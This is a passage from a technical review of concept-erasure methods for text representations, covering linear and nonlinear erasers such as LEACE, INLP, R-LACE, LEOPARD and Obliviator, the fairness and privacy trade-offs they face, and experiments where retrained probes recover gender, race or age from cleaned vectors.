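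Within-label covariance can survive LEACE even when the label and the attribute are unrelated. LEACE deletes only one direction, so if the covariances c₀ and c₁ are nonzero and point along different lines, some covariance remains within at least one label.

### Why the two guarantees conflict

He and colleagues prove that linear erasure cannot avoid this conflict. If the task label and the attribute are associated, no released representation that keeps a linear task signal can be linearly guarded both overall and within each task label.

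The proof uses the covariance formula, whose left side is zero under overall guarding. The within-label part of the covariance for the cleaned representation must therefore equal −q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀). This is nonzero if the label is associated with the attribute and the two label classes still have different average vectors. At least one of c₀ and c₁ is then nonzero, so linear guarding fails within that label.

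The same conflict appears in any linear score for the task. Suppose surgeons score one point higher than nurses on average, and gender makes no difference within a profession. Men then average 0.6 points more than women because a larger share of men are surgeons. Overall guarding does not allow that difference, so a useful linear score has to offset it, either by shifting one group's scores or by separating the professions by different amounts for men and women.

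This kind of shift makes the task harder for linear models. Afterward, a male surgeon scores only 0.4 points above a female nurse on average, while a female surgeon scores 1.6 points above a male nurse. He and colleagues derive the effect on AUROC for normally distributed scores with equal variance. If the score originally ranked a surgeon above a nurse 90% of the time, the AUROC for male surgeons against female nurses falls to 0.70. These pairs make up 64% of all surgeon–nurse pairs, so the overall AUROC drops to about 0.77. Nonlinear models may be able to undo the shift, but the guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear attackers.

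A well-known version of this conflict in fair classification concerns decisions instead of vectors. Independence (demographic parity) requires a decision to have the same distribution in every group. Separation (equalized odds) requires this only among people with the same true label. A perfect predictor satisfies separation but violates independence whenever the groups have different rates of positive labels. When a binary label and a binary attribute are associated, only a decision unrelated to the label satisfies both. He et al. apply this result to representations. If a cleaned representation is independent of an attribute associated with the task label but is still informative about the task, it must leak the attribute among examples that share at least one of the task labels.

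### A release that is independent and still revealing

Conditional leakage doesn't require correlation between label and attribute. An example from He and colleagues uses two independent fair coin flips, W and Z, and releases their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. The released bit is 1 half the time for either value of Z, so no classifier can predict Z from it better than chance, but anyone who also knows W can compute Z exactly.

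The same construction works for the surgeons and nurses because their percentages are symmetric. The exclusive-or of gender and profession is 1 for male nurses, who are 20% of the men, and for female surgeons, who are 20% of the women. These groups are also 20% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons, respectively, so the exclusive-or alone predicts neither gender nor profession.

By some definitions, this useless bit is a perfect erasure. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information with the attribute, and measures utility as mutual information with the original representation. Under its assumptions, including that the two groups never share a vector, perfect erasure can keep at most H(X | Z), the uncertainty about the vector that remains once the attribute is known. For the two-coordinate representation (W, Z), this cap is 0.72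 bits, and the exclusive-or reaches it. The bit also meets both conditions Simai and colleagues set for their autoencoder, since it is independent of gender and, together with gender, can reconstruct the original vector.

Both definitions are independent of the task by design, so that one release can serve many purposes. As a result, they don't distinguish information about profession from any other information. Simai and colleagues assume that the content worth keeping is independent of the attribute, and they acknowledge that full preservation and full erasure are incompatible when it isn't. In their simulations, a small dependence degraded the results only slightly. But a gap of 60 percentage points is not a small dependence, and a recruiter would want to keep the information about profession.

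### The cost in errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019) show in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if predictions of a two-valued label are independent of the attribute, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates (their shares of positive labels). In the example, the sum is at least 0.6, so at least one group has an error rate of 30% or more.

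The proof starts from independence, which means that a model predicts "surgeon" for the same share r of men and women. Since 80% of men and 20% of women are surgeons, its error rate is at least |0.8 − r| for men and |r − 0.2| for women. These error rates sum to at least 0.6 for any r. A predictor can reach this bound by classifying three eighths of the male surgeons as nurses and three eighths of the female nurses as surgeons. It then predicts "surgeon" for half of each group and is wrong about 30% of each. It also leaks gender within professions, because every nurse it classifies as a surgeon is a woman.

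This loss can be hard to see in overall accuracy. If women made up 10% of the data, a model could classify every man correctly and predict "surgeon" for 80% of the women. Its error rate would be 6% overall but 60% among women.

When independence is only approximate, the bound is the difference in base rates minus the remaining gap in predicted rates. Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off by increasing an adversary's weight in training on census data, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had incomes of at least $50,000.

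| Adversary's weight | Gap in predicted rates | Sum of group error rates | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.157 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.166 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.201 |

Most of the gap had closed by a weight of 5, with few added errors. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 barely narrowed the gap further but added far more errors than all the earlier steps combined. The bound at that point is only about 0.17 because it leaves out the errors that any model makes when income is hard to predict.

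The bound doesn't apply to linear guarding alone. In the LEACE example, a threshold at 0.5 separates surgeons from nurses without error, and the predicted rates remain 80% and 20%. The bound also concerns independence specifically, not every notion of fairness. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) proposes accuracy parity, meaning equal error rates across groups, which a perfect predictor satisfies even when base rates differ.

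### When every other attribute counts as sensitive

A custodian may want to hide more than a single chosen attribute. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) examines the proposal that a shared representation should reveal the task label and nothing else. The term "least privilege" comes from computer security, where it means that every program and user should have only the access they need for the job.

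Their definition accepts whatever the label itself reveals, which they call fundamental leakage. It then compares two attackers, one who sees only the label and one who also sees the representation. A representation satisfies least privilege with parameter γ if, for every attribute S,

(accuracy in guessing S from representation and label) / (accuracy in guessing S from label alone) ≤ 2^γ

Usefulness is likewise the base-2 logarithm of a ratio, the accuracy of predicting the label from the representation divided by the accuracy of the best constant guess. The theorem is that usefulness can't exceed γ if every label has a nonzero probability for every input. For example, if there are two equally common labels and the representation predicts them with 90% accuracy, the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. There must then be some attribute that an attacker guesses correctly at least 1.8 times as often with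 the representation as with the label alone.

In the proof, the attribute that the representation reveals most is essentially the identity of the input, with common inputs split into several rarer values so that none is easy to guess. Knowing the label would reduce what is left to reveal only if the label ruled out some inputs. By assumption, it rules out none, so the worst-case leakage is the same with or without the label. That leakage is always at least as large as the usefulness.

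If the label is instead a fixed function of the input, the custodian can release the label and leak nothing more. Stadler and colleagues consider their assumption realistic where labels are noisy or subjective, such as whether a face is smiling. But the assumption depends only on whether a probability is exactly zero, so a one-in-a-billion chance of a mislabelled case is enough for the full trade-off to apply. The theorem rules out a guarantee that nothing else leaks, but it doesn't identify the attribute that leaks, which may be an artificial one that nobody cares about. It therefore doesn't rule out hiding a specific attribute such as gender.

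Their experiments give some evidence that ordinary attributes leak too. They trained networks on some of 13,143 face photographs, using each of 12 attributes in turn as the task and as the attacker's target. For every task, the representation improved guesses of at least one other attribute, compared with using the label alone, by more than it improved predictions of the task. Using gradient reversal to suppress the worst-leaking attribute for each task reduced that attribute's leakage, but another attribute's leakage always exceeded the threshold. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect.

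Local differential privacy adds enough randomness that any two inputs could plausibly have produced the same output. Stadler and colleagues show that a map with this protection at level ε also satisfies least privilege with γ = ε. Under their assumption, least-privilege learning is therefore subject to the same limit on usefulness, although some researchers had hoped it would reduce accuracy less than local differential privacy does.

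### What should count as leakage

Researchers disagree about whether the AUROC of 0.8 in the surgeon example is a leak. On the broad view, a leak is any information that helps predict the attribute, while on the narrow view it is only the part of that information that goes beyond the permitted task.

The best-known case for the narrow view comes from a dispute over the 2020 US census. Kenny and others predicted voters' ethnicity from their names and addresses, using 2010 census data protected by differential privacy. They found the predictions about as accurate as those made from the same data without differential privacy, and concluded that the protection might be inadequate. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that this conclusion confuses knowledge about populations with knowledge about individuals. For example, anyone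 who knows from studies that smoking causes cancer can infer that a man who smokes is at higher risk. The studies did not violate his privacy, and the inference holds even if he took no part in them. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same objection to judging privacy by comparing an attacker's beliefs before and after a data release, because that comparison treats general knowledge as a privacy violation.

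Audits that ignore this baseline can also exaggerate what an attack achieves. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested attacks that use a trained model to infer a missing attribute of people in its training data. On census records, always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, imputing race from the other fields was right 82% of the time, and the best attack that queried the model was right 83% of the time. Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, found that several prominent papers on anonymized data overstate the risk, in some cases because they lack a correct baseline of this kind.

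The broad view focuses on the person affected. A woman may face the same discrimination whether an employer infers her gender from her profession or from some other feature. She may also not know what the permitted label reveals. In the face data of Stadler and colleagues, the label "attractive" helps predict gender, which someone who agreed to share only that label might not expect. They note that a provider could never list every attribute a label reveals, though it could test for the most sensitive ones.

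Imputation also requires the attacker to know the correlation, which the attacker may learn only from the release. Jayaraman and Evans tried to identify Hispanic patients in Texas hospital records, scoring each attack on the 100 patients it was most confident about. When the attacker had 5,000 records to learn from, imputation was right for 62% of these patients and an attack that used the model's internals was right for 64%. With only 50 records, imputation fell to 24% while the other attack still reached 50%. Jayaraman and Evans agree that imputation is the right baseline, but they count it as a privacy risk when a model reveals population patterns that the attacker did not already know. Bun and colleagues' argument is weaker in such cases, because it relies on patterns that science has already made public or should make public.

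Fairness gives another reason for the broad view. The narrow view takes the task label as given. If the label records past hiring decisions that favoured men, conditioning on it treats the result of discrimination as permitted information.

For a release with one agreed task and a trustworthy label, the narrow standard is the better target, because an eraser can meet the broad one only by losing accuracy or by leaking the attribute within labels. Before any erasure, the custodian has to decide separately whether the label should be available at all. The imputation ceiling measures how much of the attribute the label would reveal. A custodian who doesn't know what recipients will use the vectors for has no label to condition on, so can apply only the broad standard.

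## Experiments that retrain the attacker on cleaned text representations

Theory shows which classifiers could recover an attribute after removal, but how much of the attribute remains in real text representations has to be measured. Researchers began doing this in 2018 by training new classifiers on the cleaned vectors.

### Word vectors without a gender direction

In 2016, Bolukbasi and others measured a word's gender bias by its "he" minus "she" component, and they removed that component from every word that is not gendered by definition. In 2018, Zhao and others trained new vectors, GN-GloVe, that concentrate gender in the last coordinate, which users can then drop. Both methods scored well on the measure they were designed to reduce.

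Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, checked whether the rest of the vector still revealed the deleted component. They used the original vectors to label words as male-biased or female-biased, leaving out words such as "mother" and "queen". Among the most biased were "burly" and "rookie" (male) and "petite" and "sassy" (female). In one test, they sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters by distance alone. In another, they trained a support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. The table gives the percentage of words assigned to the correct gender in each test. The "before" figures for GN-GloVe come from ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same texts.

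| Test | Bolukbasi, before | Bolukbasi, after | GN-GloVe, before | GN-GloVe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 99.9 | 92.5 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Classification | 98.3 | 88.9 | 98.7 | 96.5 |

The clusters survive because deleting one direction barely changes the distances between words. If u is the deleted unit direction, the dot product of two cleaned vectors is

x′·y′ = x·y − (u·x)(u·y)

If two words each have a component of 0.2 along u, removing u lowers their dot product by only 0.04. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it remains near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which carry the same stereotype. Gonen and Goldberg also scored each word by how many of its nearest neighbours were originally male-biased. The correlation between this score and the word's own original bias fell only from 0.741 to 0.686 for the Bolukbasi vectors, and from 0.773 to 0.736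 for GN-GloVe.

These tests show that the deleted component was largely redundant, since the remaining coordinates predict it. They are weaker evidence about typical words, because the test words were the most biased in the vocabulary. Even a linear classifier identified the gender label 80.7% of the time after Ravfogel and colleagues deleted ten hand-picked gender directions from GloVe vectors for comparison with INLP.

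### An adversary at chance and an attacker above it

Adversarial training seemed to avoid the problem of choosing a direction, since the adversary learns where the attribute is. Elazar and Goldberg tested this on tweets. Their encoder was a recurrent network that processed the words in order and output 300 numbers. The task was to predict either the tweet's sentiment, as indicated by emojis, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They removed the emojis or mentions from the text and balanced the data so that neither task label gave any information about the attribute.

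Even so, when they trained the encoder for sentiment with no adversary, an attacker recovered race from its output with 64.5% accuracy. They then added an adversary behind a gradient reversal layer. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy on the development tweets was 49.0%, which looks like complete removal. But a new attacker trained on the frozen encoder's output reached 56.0%. Sampling error on 10,000 independent tweets would be about half a percentage point, so the gap is far too large to be noise.

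Elazar and Goldberg gave the attacker the same architecture as the adversary and trained and tested it on the same tweets, so a stronger probe or extra data cannot explain its success. The difference was that the encoder stayed fixed while the attacker trained, whereas it had kept changing while the adversary trained. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy rose to 59.7%.

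Race leaked more when the task was detecting mentions, with attackers reaching 63.1% accuracy. On PAN16, a second collection of tweets labelled with each writer's gender and age, attackers reached 58.5% for gender and 57.3% for age. The adversary's accuracy was near 50% in every case.

### Why the training adversary is a weak judge

A one-dimensional example shows how an adversary can stay at chance while the attribute remains fully exposed. Suppose the encoder outputs a for one group and −a for the other, and the groups are equally large. The adversary multiplies this output by a weight w and guesses the group from the sign. If aw is positive, it is right about everyone, and if aw is negative, it is wrong about everyone. With cross-entropy loss, λ = 1 and very small training steps, gradient reversal changes the two numbers at the rates

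dw/dt = a·s and da/dt = −w·s, where s = 1/(1 + e^(aw))

Therefore a² + w² is constant, so the pair (a, w) circles the origin and never settles at a = 0, the only value that removes the attribute. When the weights are small, s stays close to one half, the pair moves at a nearly constant speed, and the adversary is right about half the time. But the encoder separates the groups perfectly except at the instants when a crosses zero, so an attacker trained on a frozen copy will almost always classify everyone correctly.

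Real encoders have many coordinates and must also learn a task, so training can go wrong in ways other than this cycle. More generally, the encoder is trained against the adversary's current weights, but removing the attribute requires that even the best classifier fitted to the encoder's current output can't predict it. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) attributes specific failures of the method to this difference. It also reports encoder–adversary pairs that got stuck in local minima, where the adversary predicted the attribute badly but a classifier trained afterwards predicted it easily.

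The failure can be much larger than in the tweet experiments. In the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict professions from biographies while training it against an adversary that predicted gender. By the end of training, the adversaries' accuracy was close to chance. New classifiers then recovered gender with 99.6% accuracy when the adversary had been a small neural network and 99.2% when it had been linear, compared with 96.9% when there had been no adversary.

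### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

The adversary may have been too weak, so Elazar and Goldberg tried giving it up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, raising its weight λ from 1 to as much as 5, and training several adversaries at once from different random starting points. The table shows the attacker's accuracy (%) for each attribute under the best setting of each change. The task was sentiment prediction when the attribute was race, and mention detection when it was gender or age.

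| Training | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 64.5 | 60.1 | 59.4 |
| Standard adversary | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| Larger adversary | 56.2 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| Heavier adversary | 57.3 | 54.9 | 53.2 |
| Five adversaries | 54.8 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

No change worked best for all three attributes, and none brought the attacker's score down to 50%. The figures also somewhat overstate how well the changes worked, because picking the setting with the lowest attacker score favours lucky runs. Stronger pressure also had limits, since the encoder could not learn sentiment at all at λ = 5, and the main task could not be trained with ten adversaries.

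Adding adversaries may help less than expected because they tend to learn the same thing. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) found that an ensemble of adversaries behaves much like a single one unless training includes a penalty that makes them differ from each other. The penalty significantly reduced linear leakage from the hidden representation. The paper also found that adversarial methods generally reduced leakage substantially in the model's output but only a little in the hidden layer.

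The results were worse when the attribute helped with the task. Elazar and Goldberg built an unbalanced version of the sentiment data in which one dialect dominated the positive tweets and the other the negative ones. They kept the attacker's own data balanced so that it could not score well by inferring race from sentiment. The attacker reached 73.5% accuracy without an adversary and 60.6% with the standard one. Every larger or more heavily weighted adversary left more leakage than the standard one, with attacker accuracy between 62.0% and 69.4%. Using five adversaries together reduced attacker accuracy to 58.6% but also lowered sentiment accuracy to 71.5%. Sentiment accuracy was 76.8% with the standard adversary and 79.5% with none.

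### What was left in the tweets

The gap may have been due to overfitting, with the attribute fully removed from the training tweets but not from others. To check this, Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the adversary's training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. If the attribute had been fully removed from those tweets, the attackers would have scored 50%. They scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so it had not been fully removed even from the training data.

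Some of the remaining leakage came from rare words. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment with ten random seeds and collected the tweets that at least nine attackers classified the same way. Words in these tweets were significantly less common in the training data than words in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. A plausible reason is that training adjusts a word's vector only when the word occurs, so the vector for an unusual spelling used mainly by one group gets few adjustments.

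Rare words are unlikely to be the main source of the leakage, though. Elazar and Goldberg also combined the word vectors of one encoder with the recurrent layer of another. An attacker predicted race with 59.3% accuracy from unprotected word vectors and a protected recurrent layer, and with 67.8% accuracy from the reverse combination. Most of the leakage therefore came from how the network combined words. Some of the tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly also had distinctive syntax, such as "Going over Bae house".

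### Nonlinear probes after INLP and R-LACE

Linear erasers replaced unstable adversarial training with a target that can be checked, and they met it. After 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues found that a linear SVM's accuracy on gender-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. In the clustering test that the 2016 method had failed, the overlap between clusters and gender fell from 100% to 0.31%.

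A neural network with one hidden layer still recovered the removed attribute with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this and state that attributes are not protected against nonlinear classifiers. Neighbourhoods also kept much of their bias, as the correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

R-LACE hid gender from linear classifiers by removing far fewer directions than INLP. On the same kind of word vectors, removing one direction with R-LACE reduced a linear SVM's accuracy at predicting gender to almost 50%, while accuracy was still above chance after INLP removed 20. On BERT representations of biographies, removing one direction with R-LACE reduced gender accuracy from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the majority gender, and profession accuracy fell only from 79.1% to 78.9%. INLP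 had to remove about 100 directions for similar protection, and profession accuracy fell to 71.9%. But on the word vectors, both a Gaussian-kernel SVM and a network with 128 hidden units still predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy after R-LACE.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection based on group averages prevents linear classifiers from recovering the attribute about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It concludes that INLP's additional rounds are unlikely to remove subtler forms of bias.

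In the INLP experiment, the Gaussian-kernel SVM that Gonen and Goldberg had used as a probe scored at chance on the vectors from which the neural network recovered gender. An auditor who relied on that SVM would have concluded that gender had been removed. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, later applied the same kind of SVM to GloVe vectors with the same word lists and obtained very different results.

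| Eraser | Linear SVM (%) | Gaussian-kernel SVM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| INLP | 55.0 | 94.4 |
| R-LACE | 53.8 | 92.5 |
| Kernelised erasure | 60.0 | 96.2 |
| Iskander and colleagues' method | 56.6 | 69.9 |

Neither paper explains why the SVM failed on INLP's output in one study and reached 94.4% in the other. These classifiers are sensitive to kernel width, and a poorly chosen width can leave them at chance accuracy, so a difference in tuning is a likely cause.

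Iskander and colleagues' own eraser repeatedly trains a small neural network to predict gender and moves each vector towards that network's decision boundary. It did much better than the other erasers against a type of classifier it had not been trained on, but its 69.9% leakage was still large.

### Guarding against one kernel and testing with others

If linear guarding fails because the attribute is also encoded nonlinearly, a single nonlinear feature space might contain all of it. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in the kernelised-erasure paper. They removed gender from GloVe vectors using one kernel at a time, then attacked the cleaned vectors with the same kernel, other kernels and a small neural network. Before erasure, every kernel predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy.

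The rows below show the kernel used for erasure, and the columns show the attacker. Accuracy is in per cent. In the "same kernel" column, the attacker also used the same settings as the eraser. The attackers in the other columns used fixed settings, so the polynomial attacker's settings differ from the polynomial eraser's.

| Erased with | Same kernel | Polynomial | Gaussian | Laplace | Linear | Neural network |
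|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 55 | 97 |
| Gaussian | 69 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 59 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 61 | 97 |
| Linear | 54 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 54 | 97 |

Erasure worked reasonably well against an attacker that used the same kernel and settings as the eraser. Changing only the settings of a polynomial kernel raised the attacker's accuracy from 59% to 98%. Combining several kernels in the eraser did not help, and the neural network reached 97% accuracy whichever kernel the eraser used. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that none of the kernels they tried fully captured gender.

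The bottom row matters most for choosing an eraser. Linear erasure did as well as nonlinear erasure against attackers with new kernels. Nonlinear erasure gave extra protection only when the custodian had correctly anticipated the attacker.

Using a more complicated kernel also did not always make the attacker stronger. An attacker with a sigmoid kernel scored 49% in every case, below even the linear one, so an audit with that kernel would have passed every eraser in the table.

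### Lower bounds and small residues

Each of these accuracies, when measured on new examples, is a lower bound on the best possible attacker's accuracy, apart from sampling error. For INLP on word vectors, changing only the probe raised the published bound from chance with a linear SVM to 85.0% with a small network, and then to 94.4% when Iskander and colleagues repeated the erasure. Failed probes, however many there are, don't establish an upper bound. This also applies to the erasers from 2025 and 2026 that resist more probes.

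Recovery by a probe also doesn't establish harm. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) argued that the leakage in the tweets might be a quirk of one sample. The gender and age data came from 436 Twitter users, and a random split can put tweets by the same person in both the training and test sets. An attacker might then succeed by learning personal habits that are unrelated to gender or age in general.

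Barrett and colleagues repeated the mention-detection experiment and tested the attackers on authors who were absent from the training data. On the adversarially trained encoder, the attackers' accuracy was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. They then applied the same attackers to other Twitter data, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, where gender accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 52.6%. Age accuracy was about 50% on reviews and social media but 55.1% on blogs. Attackers trained on the encoder without an adversary did no better than 51.6% on any of these sources. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the detected biases would not affect the model's decisions on new samples.

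The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Accuracy on new authors from the original collection was lower but still significantly above chance, so the leakage did not come only from recognising individuals. The tests on other sources also reused attackers trained on the original tweets. The patterns those attackers had learned did not transfer, but a new attacker trained on representations of hotel reviews might have found different ones. Barrett and colleagues also did not retest race, which leaked most in the original study and whose dialect-based labels are closely tied to the wording of the tweets.

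*LEACE* argues that nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary for controlling what a network uses, because interpretability research suggests that deep networks represent many features in linear subspaces. It proposes "concept scrubbing", which applies the linear eraser at every layer so that later layers have less opportunity to rebuild the concept. This argument concerns the model's own processing, and separate tests are needed to show whether removal changes its decisions. An attacker who holds the vectors can use any classifier, and Ravfogel and colleagues proved that even a linear one with several output classes can recover a linearly guarded attribute.

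Even slight leakage from each text can threaten privacy when an attacker has many texts by the same person. An attacker who predicts an attribute correctly for 56% of single tweets could take a majority vote over 101 tweets by one person. If the errors were independent, the vote would be right about 89% of the time. Errors on one person's tweets are probably correlated, which would lower that figure, but accuracy on single tweets can still understate what an attacker learns about someone who has written many.

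## Experiments on erasers built to resist nonlinear probes

Kernelised erasure protects only against classifiers that use one chosen set of nonlinear features. Newer erasers are designed to give the cleaned vectors of every group the same distribution, so that no classifier could tell the groups apart. Training them requires a measure of how far apart the distributions are, and several use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) or a closely related measure.

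### How HSIC measures dependence

HSIC uses one kernel for the vectors, with nonlinear features Φ(X), and another for the attribute, with features Ψ(Z). It is the sum of the squared covariances between all pairs of features:

HSIC(X, Z) = Σᵢⱼ Cov(Φᵢ(X), Ψⱼ(Z))²

For a two-valued attribute, Ψ(Z) can have one entry per value, set to 1 for the value that applies and 0 for the other. The formula then simplifies to

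HSIC(X, Z) = 2p²(1 − p)² ‖m₁ − m₀‖²

where p is the share of cases with Z = 1, and m₁ and m₀ are the two groups' average feature lists.

Whether an HSIC of zero implies independence depends on the kernel. With a quadratic kernel, HSIC is zero for the eight clusters at (±1, ±1, ±1), although a cubic classifier recovers Z from them. A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different average features. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) has this property, so HSIC with this kernel is zero only if X and Z are independent.

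This holds for the population value, which nobody observes. With n examples, the usual estimate is

(1/n²) trace(KHLH)

K holds the kernel's similarity score for every pair of vectors, L holds the same for every pair of attribute values, and H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts averages. The estimate is almost always slightly above zero even when X and Z are independent, so a custodian can't test for independence by checking whether the estimate is zero. Sampling noise can also hide a weak dependence.

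HSIC can also be tiny when the attribute is still perfectly recoverable. Suppose two equally large groups sit at +a and −a on a line. With a Gaussian kernel of width σ, HSIC is (1 − e^(−2a²/σ²))/4. That is 0.216 when a = σ and 0.00005 when a = σ/100, but in both cases a threshold at zero separates the groups perfectly. An encoder could therefore lower its HSIC just by shrinking its output. Akbari and colleagues and Simai and colleagues both normalise the vectors to prevent this. Normalising does not help if one coordinate separates the groups by a distance much smaller than the spread of the other coordinates.

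Akbari and colleagues trained a single deep encoder to minimise HSIC, and their neural-network attackers then scored at chance. An SVM with a narrow Gaussian kernel, however, recovered gender with about 80% accuracy. After the vectors were compressed to fewer dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the SVM. The original vectors therefore still contained the attribute, and the networks may have missed it because those vectors were hard to train on.

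### Spreading groups out and matching their distributions

FaRM, which Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi published in 2022, was an early alternative to adversarial and kernel methods. It uses a measure from rate-distortion theory, the number of bits needed to record a set of vectors to a fixed precision, which grows as the vectors spread out. FaRM trains a network to increase this number among vectors that share an attribute value, so that no group stays in a compact cluster. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) introduced FaRM's successor, KRaM, which adds constraints on the feature space and also handles continuous attributes. Spreading each group out makes a boundary between groups harder to find, but it doesn't guarantee that their distributions match.

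Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, aimed at the distributions directly. Their eraser, LEOPARD, minimises ‖m₁ − m₀‖², known as the squared maximum mean discrepancy. For a two-valued attribute, this is HSIC up to a constant factor. The edit itself is linear, x′ = UUᵀx, where U has r columns. Training minimises

γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + ‖m₁ − m₀‖²

The γ term keeps the columns of U perpendicular and of unit length, so that the edit is an orthogonal projection onto r dimensions.

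A linear edit can prevent nonlinear probes from recovering an attribute if it deletes enough. In the four-cluster example, where Z depends on the sign of x₁x₂, LEACE changes nothing. Keeping only x₁ removes all the information in x₂, but it makes the two groups identical, because x₁ is 1 half the time and −1 half the time in each.

Saillenfest and Lemberger compared LEOPARD with their own reimplementations of FaRM and KRaM. The attackers were neural networks from the scikit-learn library, and the table gives average accuracy over five runs. The LEOPARD rows are for a version that applies LEACE first. Chance accuracy is 53.5% for gender and 50% for race.

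| Eraser | Gender (%) | Profession (%) | Race (%) | Sentiment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.0 | 88.0 | 75.8 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 | – | – |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1 | 54.1 | – | – |
| LEOPARD, 15 dimensions | – | – | 57.2 | 70.2 |

On the biographies, LEOPARD with 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions leaked slightly less than KRaM and kept 14 points more profession accuracy. On the tweets, it leaked more and kept less accuracy. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to LEOPARD's linear projection, which may have to delete a large subspace to remove an attribute that the model encodes nonlinearly.

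The ranking also depends on the measure of leakage. Gender was easier to predict after FaRM than after KRaM or any of these versions of LEOPARD. But by description length, which reflects how hard the labels are for a probe to learn, FaRM protected gender best.

### Obliviator's rounds and its ten attackers

Obliviator alternates between training an encoder and refining the encoder's output. In each round, the encoder is a small neural network trained to minimise

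HSIC(X′, Z) − a·HSIC(X′, X) − b·HSIC(X′, Xᵢ) − c·HSIC(X′, W)

Here X′ is the encoder's output, X is the original vector, Xᵢ is the input to the current round, and a, b and c are weights. The subtracted terms reward the encoder for keeping useful information. The version without task labels, which the paper calls unsupervised, leaves out the last term.

The refinement step finds smooth functions of X′ that correlate as strongly as possible with X, Xᵢ and W but have zero covariance with the features of Z. This is an eigenvalue problem, so standard linear algebra solves it without gradient descent. The values of these functions become the input to the next round. Akbari and colleagues found that encoders trained in a single step without the refinement stopped improving before the attribute was gone.

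They tested each eraser with ten attackers and reported the highest accuracy. Three were neural networks with two hidden layers, trained from different starting points, and seven were Gaussian-kernel SVMs with different settings. The earlier erasers in the comparison included INLP, FaRM, KRaM and kSAL, a kernel method from 2023. The table shows how far above chance the attackers' highest accuracy remained against the best of these earlier erasers. "Frozen" means that the language model was used as published, and "fine-tuned" means that its weights were adjusted to the task before erasure.

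| Data | Fine-tuned BERT | Frozen BERT |
|---|---|---|
| DIAL, mention detection | 12 points | 12 points |
| DIAL, sentiment | 13 points | 9 points |
| Bias in Bios | 14 points | 8 points |

Attackers scored close to chance against Obliviator in all six cases. Against KRaM, Saillenfest and Lemberger had found scores only 3 points above chance on biographies encoded with frozen BERT, but here they were at least 8 points above. Differences in implementation and tuning may explain part of the gap, but the highest score among ten attackers will also be higher than the average score of one kind.

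Akbari and colleagues also tried random forests and a network with five hidden layers, which recovered less of the attribute than the original ten. By the end of erasure, the five-layer network was barely more accurate than chance, even on its training examples. They treat this as strong evidence that the groups overlap, since flexible networks can usually memorise their training data. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their SVM result shows that a network can fail on vectors that still contain the attribute.

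### What complete erasure costs

A trade-off curve plots task accuracy against the attackers' accuracy as erasure proceeds. At every level of leakage, Obliviator kept more task accuracy than the earlier erasers. The last few points of leakage took the longest to remove. On frozen BERT representations of biographies, without profession labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to lower the attackers' accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance.

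Erasure did less damage to representations from more capable models. The trade-off curves for GPT-2 resembled those for BERT, while those for Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek were clearly better. With profession labels, Akbari and colleagues saw only a mild loss of profession accuracy on DeepSeek. They suggest that the trade-off reflects how the model has mixed gender with profession, and not necessarily a real-world link between them. Both can matter. A better model may separate the two more cleanly, but where professions differ in their share of women, making representations fully independent of gender must still reduce profession accuracy somewhat.

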